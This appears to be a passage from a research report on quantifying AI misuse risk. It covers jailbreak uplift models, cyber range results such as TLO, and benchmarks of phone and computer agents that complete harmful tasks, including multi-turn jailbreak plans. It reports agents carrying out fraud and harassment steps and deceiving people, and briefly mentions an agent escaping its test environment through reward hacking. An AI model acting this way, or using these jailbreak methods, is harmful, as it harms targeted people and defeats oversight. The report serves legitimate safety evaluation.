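The equation treats E(r) as a single number, but evasion takes some people longer than others, and using the average could hide much of the risk. Suppose an attempt takes two weeks of work plus the time spent on evasion, and everyone gives up after four weeks in total. If evasion takes half of the people one week and the other half five weeks, the faster half finish after three weeks. Using the average evasion time of three weeks would give a total of five weeks and wrongly imply that nobody finishes.

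### What the uplift model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

They assume that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks, and they concede that the safety case is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* earlier assumed that an attacker would need at least hundreds of requests for serious biological misuse. At three a day, 300 requests would take 100 days, which would give a developer time to react. The limit of three a day must not be too low, though, because an attacker who could use more answers than that would gain more from each jailbreak before the next patch.

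The model also assumes that attempts are independent. This does not affect expected harm if the average chance of success is right, because the expected number of successes is the same even when attempts succeed or fail together. But people share jailbreaks, so one person's discovery can cut everyone else's evasion time to almost nothing. A universal jailbreak is a common-cause failure, like the fire beneath the Browns Ferry control room. Testers working alone would miss the effect of sharing, so the developer lets them search the internet for jailbreaks and buy any that are for sale.

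The model assumes that the assistant affects only the time an attempt takes, so a and D stay the same with or without it. Better advice still counts, because it lets a person achieve more in the same time. But the model leaves out any increase in the damage from each success, as well as people who would never have tried without the assistant.

Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if the assistant had no safeguards. Real attackers could ask only for what is easy to get from the assistant and find the rest elsewhere. Having this choice can only help them, so the assumption understates the risk. The equation can even put p_post below p_none, which would mean that a person does worse with a safeguarded assistant than with none, even though they could simply ignore it. Letting testers start with the easiest requests offsets some of this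 bias, but nobody knows how much.

Even if the assumptions held, p_pre would be difficult to measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on measuring capability uplift in studies with people. In one such AISI study, non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. That study measured success at one step, but the uplift model requires the chance of completing the whole pathway for every amount of time invested.

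### One jailbreak that defeats the safeguards for everyone

Test results from before release go out of date as more people look for weaknesses, so the hypothetical developer keeps testing during deployment. The developer promises that if test results indicate the risk will exceed the threshold, it will correct this within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. People start attempts at random times, and their chances of success grow along the p_post curve. Then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working for everyone. Each person in the middle of an attempt moves to the point on the p_pre curve with the same chance of success and continues from there. The risk climbs as more people finish attempts with unrestricted help, then levels off. With the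 example's settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so they consider a one-month response sufficient.

The three-month delay comes from illustrative settings rather than data about attackers, and a lower threshold or shorter attempts would reduce it. The delay begins when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins only when it identifies the danger, so the developer has at most two months to identify it. The simulation also omits the added risk that would remain after access is restricted, because people would keep the answers they already had and some could succeed later.

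It does assume that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as one without safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this for the most capable models, which lose little of their ability under the strongest jailbreaks. It also makes the weaker assumption that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when. News of a jailbreak that works on everything could prompt many people to start at the same time, which would make the risk rise faster.

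The program may also contain an error in the other direction. The paper's pseudo-code adds a person's progress before the jailbreak to a total that already includes it. If the actual program does the same, its estimate of the rise in risk is too large, and the true delay under these settings is longer than three months.

### Cautious estimates and a toy model

Clymer and colleagues want the developer to be cautious wherever the evidence is thin, for example by using testers who are more skilled than novices and by setting a high limit on useful requests. If the estimated risk is still below the threshold, the true risk should be too. This holds only if the cautious choices outweigh the errors that understate risk, such as those from assuming unchanged requests and a fixed number of attempts. Even testers who are better than the average novice may miss a jailbreak that one of many thousands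 of users finds.

Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and urge caution about any safety case that is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

As with SaferAI's models, the uplift estimate is easiest to defend when a developer uses it to compare two safeguards. If there are actually ten times as many attempts as estimated, the safeguard that was estimated to prevent more harm still does, but the true uplift is also ten times higher, which could put it over the threshold.

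*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both cite the example. Bengio and colleagues report that few developers use safety cases and that it is disputed whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. They also find that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The example does not set an acceptable level of risk, because Clymer and colleagues leave the threshold to the developer.

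In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that uses some of the same factors but doesn't estimate expected harm. It adds scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one before. Adding scores on such a scale roughly amounts to multiplying the underlying factors, so the total ignores links between jailbreaks. Anthropic leaves those to judgment and allows a higher level when a jailbreak is materially worse in combination with others.

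### An assistant that only answers questions

The safety case covers an assistant that cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. People must spend their own time asking questions, reading the answers and doing the work, so time is a reasonable measure of the barrier they face. An agent could do much of the work itself, make far more than three useful requests a day, and finish before the next patch. The equations also have no term for controls on an agent's actions, because E(r) counts only the time a person needs to get answers from the model.

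## One attack estimated step by step and by a complete test

Researchers can let an AI agent attempt a whole cyberattack on a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range, and count how often it succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rate from this kind of test with an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack. The estimate was 8.4 percent, while the best AI system considered succeeded 60 percent of the time in the complete test.

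### A common threshold for AI companies

Leading AI companies promise stronger safeguards for any system that crosses one of their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a system can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm it would cause. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. When GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold in April, the company added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the cyber range that month but triggered no formal requirement.

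Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard that applies to every company and that outsiders can check. To put the different cyber thresholds on one scale, they estimate how much damage an AI system would add per year. They divide attackers into five tiers by skill and consider two kinds of attack for each tier. The table shows the estimates for a system as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can use through a public service.

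| Tier | Kinds of attack | Annual harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (least skilled) | Password phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | Email fraud, ransomware on small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware on large companies, data theft from them | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| AT4 | Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
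| AT5 (states) | Disruption of infrastructure, national-scale break-ins | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For each kind of attack,

added harm = extra attempts × probability of success × damage per success.

For example, they assume that without AI there would be 50,000 ransomware attempts a year against large companies. They also assume that AI adds 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts, that 60 percent of these succeed, and that each success costs $4 million. The added damage is then 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

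The $500 billion total comes from a survey of earlier damage estimates, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values themselves and adjusted the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline added up to that total. They also count only the extra attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from their baseline of 50 percent to 60 percent, it would add another $20 billion.

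### Eight stages that multiply to 0.084

The other way to estimate the success rate for AT3 attacks is to model the attack as a chain of stages under an AND gate. The last column gives the product of the stage probabilities down to that row.

| Stage | Probability of success | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.30 |
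| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement (between machines) | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Collection | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 0.85 | 0.104 |
| Impact or monetisation | 0.80 | 0.084 |

Anterola and colleagues took these values from SaferAI's scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. They treat the result as a placeholder until experts can estimate the stages of the cyber range attack, a takeover of a company network.

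### The Last Ones

AISI built the range, called "The Last Ones" (TLO). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the simulated company has about 20 machines on four subnetworks and that the agent starts with access to the network. AISI normally gives each AI system ten attempts and stops each attempt after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

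AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reach the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead scores progress by nine milestones that group the steps. Anterola and colleagues count only complete attacks as successes, so an attempt that stops at step 31 is a failure.

The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a joint assessment with AISI, adds that the network contains an intentional attack path (CAISI, 2026).

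In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the source of the 0.60 figure, reporting 6 successes in 10. Those attempts used a newer version of Mythos Preview, so the increase reflects a change in the AI system as well as any chance variation. For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues use OpenAI's figure of 2 in 10, while AISI reports 3 in 10.

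By August 2026, four publicly released systems with private weights had completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer planned to let anyone download, completed it in 1 of 10. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US systems.

### Differences between the two attacks

Anterola and colleagues describe 0.084 and 0.60 as estimates of the same quantity and call the sevenfold difference an open modelling question. They use 0.60 to calculate harm and 0.084 only to illustrate how stages combine.

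Anterola and colleagues distrust 0.084 mainly because it describes a different attack. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, AI helped most with initial access and execution, but the hardest parts of TLO were lateral movement and exfiltration. They varied the probability of lateral movement from 0.50 to 0.80 and that of exfiltration from 0.70 to 0.95. The product moved only between about 0.05 and 0.12, so this change alone is far too small to close the gap.

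The two attacks also begin and end at different points. TLO starts after the attacker has entered the network and ends with data theft, before anyone has made money from it. Removing initial access and monetisation from the chain raises the product from 0.084 to 0.17. For the product to reach 0.60, the other five uncertain stages would have to succeed about 90 percent of the time on average. The lack of defenders in TLO may have made those stages easier, but no source measures by how much.

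The gap also depends on which AI system is tested. The chain gives 8.4 percent for all of them, while their results on the range run from no successes to seven in ten. GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 are compatible with any true rate from about 3 to 56 percent, which includes 8.4 percent. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap for Mythos Preview, because at a true rate of 8.4 percent, six or more successes in ten attempts would happen less than once in 10,000 tests.

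### How much dependence could explain

Anterola and colleagues define each stage's probability as conditional on success at all earlier stages, which would make the product of these probabilities exact. But they also say they neglect correlation between stages and do not adjust the probabilities for the attacker's skill. These statements conflict with the definition, because fully conditional probabilities already account for correlation. In their analysis of biological weapons, by contrast, they condition each stage on the type of attacker, so the estimate already includes shared skill.

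If the stage values are ordinary success rates and the stages tend to succeed together, the true chance of completing the chain is higher than 0.084. It cannot exceed 0.50, the rate for execution, because an attack cannot succeed more often than its least likely stage. SaferAI, however, asked for each stage's probability given success at the previous one, which makes the limit 0.30, the chance of achieving both initial access and execution. Either limit would be reached only if every attempt that got through execution also got through every later stage.

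Dependence therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, although ten attempts are too few to rule that out. An AI system with a true success rate of 0.30 would still succeed in six or more of ten attempts about 5 percent of the time.

The comparison cannot show how much the stages depend on each other, because the stage estimates and the complete test involve different attackers, targets and goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed could learn more from comparing composed and measured results for jailbreak safeguards because they used the same adversary and requests for both. Rates calculated from TLO's own attempts would not reveal a gap either. If nine of ten attempts reach a milestone and six of those nine finish, the conditional rates multiply to exactly the overall success rate of 0.60.

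### How the choice changes the harm total

Release conditions matter more than whether the estimate is 0.084 or 0.60. Anterola and colleagues take the harm an AI system adds under public access and multiply it by a factor that depends on how the system is released. The factor is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download, because users can copy the system, modify it and remove its safeguards. AISI notes that developers of such systems cannot monitor or ban users and that refusal training is often easy to undo.

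For trusted access, where the developer checks who its users are, the factor rises from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The middle column below shows the published totals, and the last column shows the totals recalculated with 0.084 as the success rate for both kinds of AT3 attack.

| Release condition | Annual harm added, using 0.60 | Using 0.084 |
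|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $104.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $52.4 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $30.8 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.32 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Under public access, a sevenfold change in the success rate lowers the total by only 23 percent, because nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from the two least skilled tiers. Under trusted access, the same change lowers the total by 44 percent, because identity checks keep out most unskilled attackers and AT3 attacks therefore make up about half of the remaining harm.

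The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB-53, a California law that requires developers to address the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total that comes mostly from small crimes, such as phishing attacks that cost $10,000 each. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. An AI system could exceed $1 billion on their measure without making any single catastrophe more likely.

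On this measure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion. With a success rate of 0.084, the figure would be 1.9 percent. At either success rate, the total is far above the benchmark under public access and below it under trusted access.

The release factors are much weaker evidence than either success rate, because they are the researchers' guesses. Each factor is attackers' access multiplied by the capability they retain, their working speed and their chance of avoiding detection, with an allowance for leaks then added. The product may be too low, because someone who can get past an identity check is probably also better than average at avoiding detection.

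The total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled 75 percent of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the figure for public access would fall to $30.7 billion. Adding the ten kinds of attack together creates another error, because a password stolen in one attack may be used to carry out another. Anterola and colleagues recommend using an attack tree to represent these links.

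### A threshold of one success

By this calculation, even an AI system that never completed TLO would add $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access, so the harm total gives no reason to set a threshold at the first success on the range. Anterola and colleagues propose one there anyway and say it does not depend on the dollar figures. They regard the change from no complete attacks to some as a real transition in capability, since no system released before 2026 had completed one.

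The number of attempts, the token limit and the software around the AI system would be fixed in advance, and companies would strengthen their safeguards once a system's completion rate was distinguishable from zero. The token limit matters because performance on TLO was still improving at 100 million tokens.

To stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval the rule uses, one success is enough to meet this requirement, so it has no effect. Kimi K3's single success would therefore be enough to cross the threshold. A system with a true success rate of 5 percent would cross it in 40 percent of tests with ten attempts.

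### What a cyber range leaves out

AISI concluded from the TLO results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. Using 0.60 as the success rate against large companies assumes that Mythos Preview would do equally well against them.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results make it much harder to attribute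 success on a range entirely to weak defences.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists ways that Zero Energy still differs from a real company. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI turned off one set of Windows security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI also disabled the AI systems' own safeguards.

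Some omissions make the results look too low. Zorz reports that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance. A configuration mistake had the opposite effect. It let the agents reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge, so Zero Energy did not fully test initial access either.

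## Phone agents tested for refusal, capability and completed misuse

AISI disabled the AI systems' own safeguards for tests on its Zero Energy range, so a failed attack there mostly reflected the limits of the agent's ability. An agent with its safeguards on may also fail because it refuses. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (June 2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University in China reported tests that separate refusal from inability. They studied phone-use agents, which look at an image of the phone's screen, choose an action such as tapping or typing, and repeat this until they consider the task finished.

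The researchers defined misuse as a task whose outcome would break one of six laws or regulations. They drew 144 basic tasks from violations that authorities or news media had reported. The tasks cover harassment, false information, fraud, unfair competition, inflammatory content, and illegal or regulated activities such as restricted purchases. The requests were in plain language, without jailbreaks.

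### Three levels of testing

The first level was meant to show whether an agent recognises harm. The agent saw the phone's home screen and a harmful request, and made a single decision. Sun and colleagues tested nine agents on 1,381 requests. A language model had generated the requests from the basic tasks, and people had then checked them.

For the second level, the researchers carried out all 144 tasks by hand and saved the screen and the correct action at each step. They then showed each agent the saved screens in order. An agent completed a task only if every action matched the recorded one, and its first mistake ended the attempt.

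Five of the agents also attempted 50 of the tasks on a real phone with real apps. A human reviewer had to approve each action and stopped the final harmful one. For example, if an agent tried to publish an abusive comment, the reviewer recorded the tap but blocked it. The attempt still counted as a success because the agent had done everything the task required.

The reviewer was there to prevent harm during the research and knew that every task was harmful, so the results don't show how well an action control would work in ordinary use. They also don't show whether an app would have blocked the agent. Tasks that are harmful only when repeated many times, such as mass reporting, counted as successful after two relevant actions.

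### Success and refusal rates

The table gives the results as percentages. The ninth agent, a smaller version of GUI-Owl, never refused at either of the first two levels.

| Model behind the agent | First step: refused | Recorded task: completed | Recorded task: refused | Real phone: completed | Real phone: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 39.6 | 4.9 | 86 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9 | 34.0 | 15.3 | | |
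| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 6.3 | 38.2 | 6 | 76 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5 | 27.1 | 8.3 | 78 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2 | 53.5 | 2.8 | | |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0 | 29.9 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | | |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0 | 48.6 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

On the real phone, the five agents completed 68.8 percent of tasks on average and refused 22 percent. Gemini completed all 43 tasks that it did not refuse, and Seed completed 39 of 40. GPT-5.4 refused 38 tasks and completed only 3 of the other 12.

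A tree needs conditional probabilities like these, but the 12 tasks that GPT-5.4 did not refuse are a small sample and may not be typical. Someone who used a jailbreak on the other 38 might succeed more or less often than 3 times in 12. Zhu and colleagues advise testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task before assuming that a jailbreak makes a model less capable.

### How well each level predicted the next

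Measuring refusals only at the first step underestimated how often agents refused on the phone. GPT-5.4's refusal rate was 37.9 percent at the first step and 76 percent on the phone, while Gemini's was 4.4 percent and 14 percent. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent may start a task and refuse partway through.

Differences between the sets of tasks may also have affected the rates. Claude refused 21.9 percent of requests at the first step but 15.3 percent of the recorded tasks, even though the recorded tasks gave it more chances to refuse.

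Sun and colleagues tested five agents on the same 50 tasks, both as recorded tasks and on the real phone. The two tests gave the same result for refusal in 89.6 percent of the 250 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.65. However, two of the agents never refused in either test, and they account for 100 of the matching cases. The published figures imply that the recorded tasks missed 23 or 24 of the 55 refusals on the phone. One likely reason is that a recorded task ended at the agent's first mistake, before the agent reached later screens where it might have refused.

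The two tests disagreed much more about the overall outcome (success, refusal or another kind of failure), differing in 141 of the 250 cases. In 113 of these, the agent succeeded on the phone but failed the recorded task without refusing. An agent can often reach the same goal by several routes, but only the recorded route counts as success on a recorded task, so Sun and colleagues treat success on these tasks as a lower bound.

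They also say that both tests rank the agents in the same order, but the published rates do not support this. GUI-Owl completed 48.6 percent of the recorded tasks and AutoGLM completed 29.9 percent, yet AutoGLM did better on the phone, with 96 percent to GUI-Owl's 78 percent. The recorded tasks showed that GPT-5.4 was the agent least likely to complete misuse, but not which of the other four was most capable.

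Multiplying the results of the first two levels would have predicted the third poorly. Gemini's non-refusal rate at the first step was 95.6 percent, and it completed 39.6 percent of recorded tasks. The product, 38 percent, is less than half its success rate on the phone. It also counts refusals twice, because a refused task already counts as a failure in the recorded test.

### Refusal and ability are linked

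Gemini refused 7.2 percent of harassment requests at the first step but 1.4 percent of fraud requests. It completed 52 percent of the recorded fraud tasks, compared with its average of 39.6 percent. Many fraud tasks use ordinary functions such as sending a message, which makes them easy to carry out and hard to recognise as harmful. Multiplying average rates would therefore understate the risk of fraud.

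Refusals can also be more common on tasks the agent is able to complete. Sun and colleagues tested a defence in which the model checks its own output for harm. GUI-Owl's refusals on recorded tasks rose from zero to 47.9 percent, and its completions fell from 48.6 to 8.3 percent. If the refusals had been independent of its ability, it would still have completed about 25 percent of tasks. Instead, most of the refusals replaced successes, possibly because an agent that gets further into a task has more chances to refuse.

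Some models with low refusal rates could still recognise harm. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-Plus to judge the 144 tasks instead of carrying them out, it identified 93.1 percent as harmful. GUI-Owl identified 68.8 percent, although it had refused none as an agent. The first level therefore measures whether an agent acts on its recognition of harm, and is weaker evidence of whether it recognises harm at all.

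### When a failure is not a refusal

Two agents could each complete 6 percent of harmful tasks, one because it usually refuses and the other because it usually tries and fails. A jailbreak may overcome the first agent's refusals but would not give the second the abilities it lacks. A more capable model may have those abilities but still refuse. The two agents could therefore pose very different risks, which a single success rate would not reveal.

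Sun and colleagues classified each case by the message the agent gave when it stopped. If the message contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, they assumed that the agent had mistakenly treated the task as finished. They checked 200 cases by hand and found no errors. But the list includes "cannot complete", which another agent might use to report a technical problem.

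A reply can also contain both a refusal and an admission of inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore records the two separately and reports how often they overlap. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports the refusal rate alongside the share of harmful steps the agent carried out.

Success rates can be misleading on their own. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to language models, both on their own and inside software that turns them into research agents. GPT-6-Luna alone gave harmful help in 2.7 percent of attempts and explicitly refused 46 percent. Inside one of these agents, DrugAgent, it gave harmful help in 1.3 percent and refused only 8.7 percent. Counting only harmful help makes the agent look slightly safer, even though it refused far less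 often. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve.

They also found that tests of a model alone can badly underestimate the risk from an agent built on it. An automated jailbreak search succeeded on 2 percent of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38 to 60 percent when the model ran inside the five agents.

Harm rates change when runs that failed because of inability are excluded. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 716 tasks in which the user's request was harmless but the agent could still cause damage. Its harm rate excludes runs in which the agent was incapable, so that a model does not appear safer just because it could not act. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 caused harm in 72.4 percent of runs and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in 79.6 percent. Including the incapable runs lowers the rates to about 54 and 69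 percent and roughly doubles the gap between the models, because the newer model was more often able to act and so had more opportunities to cause harm.

Even this does not fully separate refusal from incapability, because Hu and colleagues also label a run incapable if the agent refused when a safe way to do the task was available.

### Effort until the first success

Sun and colleagues made plain requests, but a determined person would try again after a refusal. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured how many attempts such a person might need. They used 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set. For each prompt, one AI model divided the task into phases and another conversed with the agent to try to get it to complete each phase. Two AI judges checked each reply, one for refusals and the other for completion of the current phase.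 Talokar and colleagues tried up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns each, and stopped when the agent completed every phase of a plan.

In a tree, the plans would be alternatives under an OR gate, while the phases of each plan would be joined by an AND gate. The paper's statistics describe the OR gate. Its main quantity is the hazard h(s), the probability that plan s succeeds given that all the earlier plans failed. The chance of at least one success within s plans is then

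1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(s)).

For example, if the first plan works for 30 percent of prompts, the second for 20 percent of those that remain and the third for 10 percent of those still left, the chance that one of the three plans works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 percent.

Talokar and colleagues also add up the chances of success after each plan, which here gives 0.30 + 0.44 + 0.50 = 1.24. A higher total means jailbreaks tend to succeed earlier, so the measure can distinguish two agents that end with the same success rate.

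The AND gate requires the probability that an agent completes the second phase after completing the first, but the hazard does not give this probability. The judges' records contain some of this information, but the paper does not report it as conditional rates. Such rates would also be hard to combine, because each plan divides the task differently.

The agents completed more of the harmful tasks in these conversations than after a single request. The average AgentHarm score, out of 100, rose from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, from 24.3 to 34.1 for GPT-5.1 and from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the increase probably comes from extra attempts, because the higher scores use the best result from up to ten plans.

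An agent could complete every phase without carrying out the task. GPT-5.1 completed all phases for 49.8 percent of prompts that did not name the tools to use, but its average AgentHarm score on those prompts was only 31.4. Talokar and colleagues explain that some models satisfied the judge with answers from their own knowledge instead of using the tools. AgentHarm's score depends on what the agent did with its tools. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), AgentHarm records a refusal separately, even if it comes after the agent has used a tool.

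When people checked the refusal judge, 98 percent of the refusals it reported were correct, and it found 93 percent of all refusals. The line between refusal and inability is still unclear, because the paper's example of a refusal is a model saying that its tools cannot analyse audio.

### Judging the whole execution

A harmful task may also consist of steps that each look legitimate. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 such computer tasks for *AgentHazard*. An AI judge read the record of the agent's actions, including its tool use, and decided whether the execution as a whole was harmful.

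Judging only the first round of instructions would have missed much of the harm. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder in the agent program OpenClaw, the judge found harm in 29.9 percent of executions after the first round and 62.4 percent after the second. If every execution judged harmful after the first round remained harmful, about 46 percent of the others became harmful in the second. Like the hazard in *Helpful to a Fault*, this probability is conditional on no harm so far. It is not the chance that an agent completes one step after succeeding at the previous one.

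The judge's verdicts also seem inconsistent. The rate for OpenClaw was 68.1 percent after three rounds but 64.1 percent for the complete execution, even though later steps cannot make an earlier harmful action harmless. For the same model in Claude Code, the paper gives an overall rate of 57.8 percent in one place and 43.0 percent in another.

Feng and colleagues do not report refusals, so a run without harm could mean that the agent refused, got stuck or misunderstood. Qwen2.5-72B caused harm in 20.4 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 80.5 percent in another program, IFlow. The model may have refused more often in Claude Code or been less able to use that program's tools.

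The paper separately tests classifiers that read the instructions before the agent acts. The best, Llama Guard 3, flagged 4.1 percent of tasks when given only the first step and 27.0 percent when given all the steps. The paper does not show how many of the harmful executions Llama Guard 3 would have prevented, which depends on how many of the tasks it flagged were ones the agents carried out.

### No evaluation of all three parts

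As of early December 2026, a search had found no public evaluation that measures safeguards, capability uplift and action controls on the same agent and combines the results in one tree. The table shows what the closest designs include.

| Design | Safeguards | Capability uplift | Action controls | How it combines results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Counts completed tasks |
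| Talokar and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Success within a number of plans |
| Feng and colleagues | Partly, without refusal rates | No | No | Judges whole executions |
| Clymer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Uplift model for a hypothetical assistant |
| Murray and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Multiplies stages of an attack |
| Yang | No | No | Yes | Joint miss rate |

The first three designs measure what an agent can do, but none compares how much harm people could cause with and without it. Sun and colleagues come closest, because they also did the 50 phone tasks by hand. They took 78 seconds per task on average, while GUI-Owl took 58 seconds and Gemini about 320. Since people can already do these tasks themselves, an agent would mainly save a wrongdoer labour. The study does not estimate how much additional misuse this would cause.

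Of the other three designs, Clymer and colleagues leave out only action controls, while Murray and colleagues and Yang each cover a single part.

Two other works multiply probabilities along a chain of failures but do not test misuse. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) uses five conditional events with assumed probabilities to simulate an agent that escapes its test environment while pursuing a high score. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) simulates failures spreading through systems such as a warehouse robot. Its risk scores are not calibrated to actual losses, so they are suitable only for comparisons.
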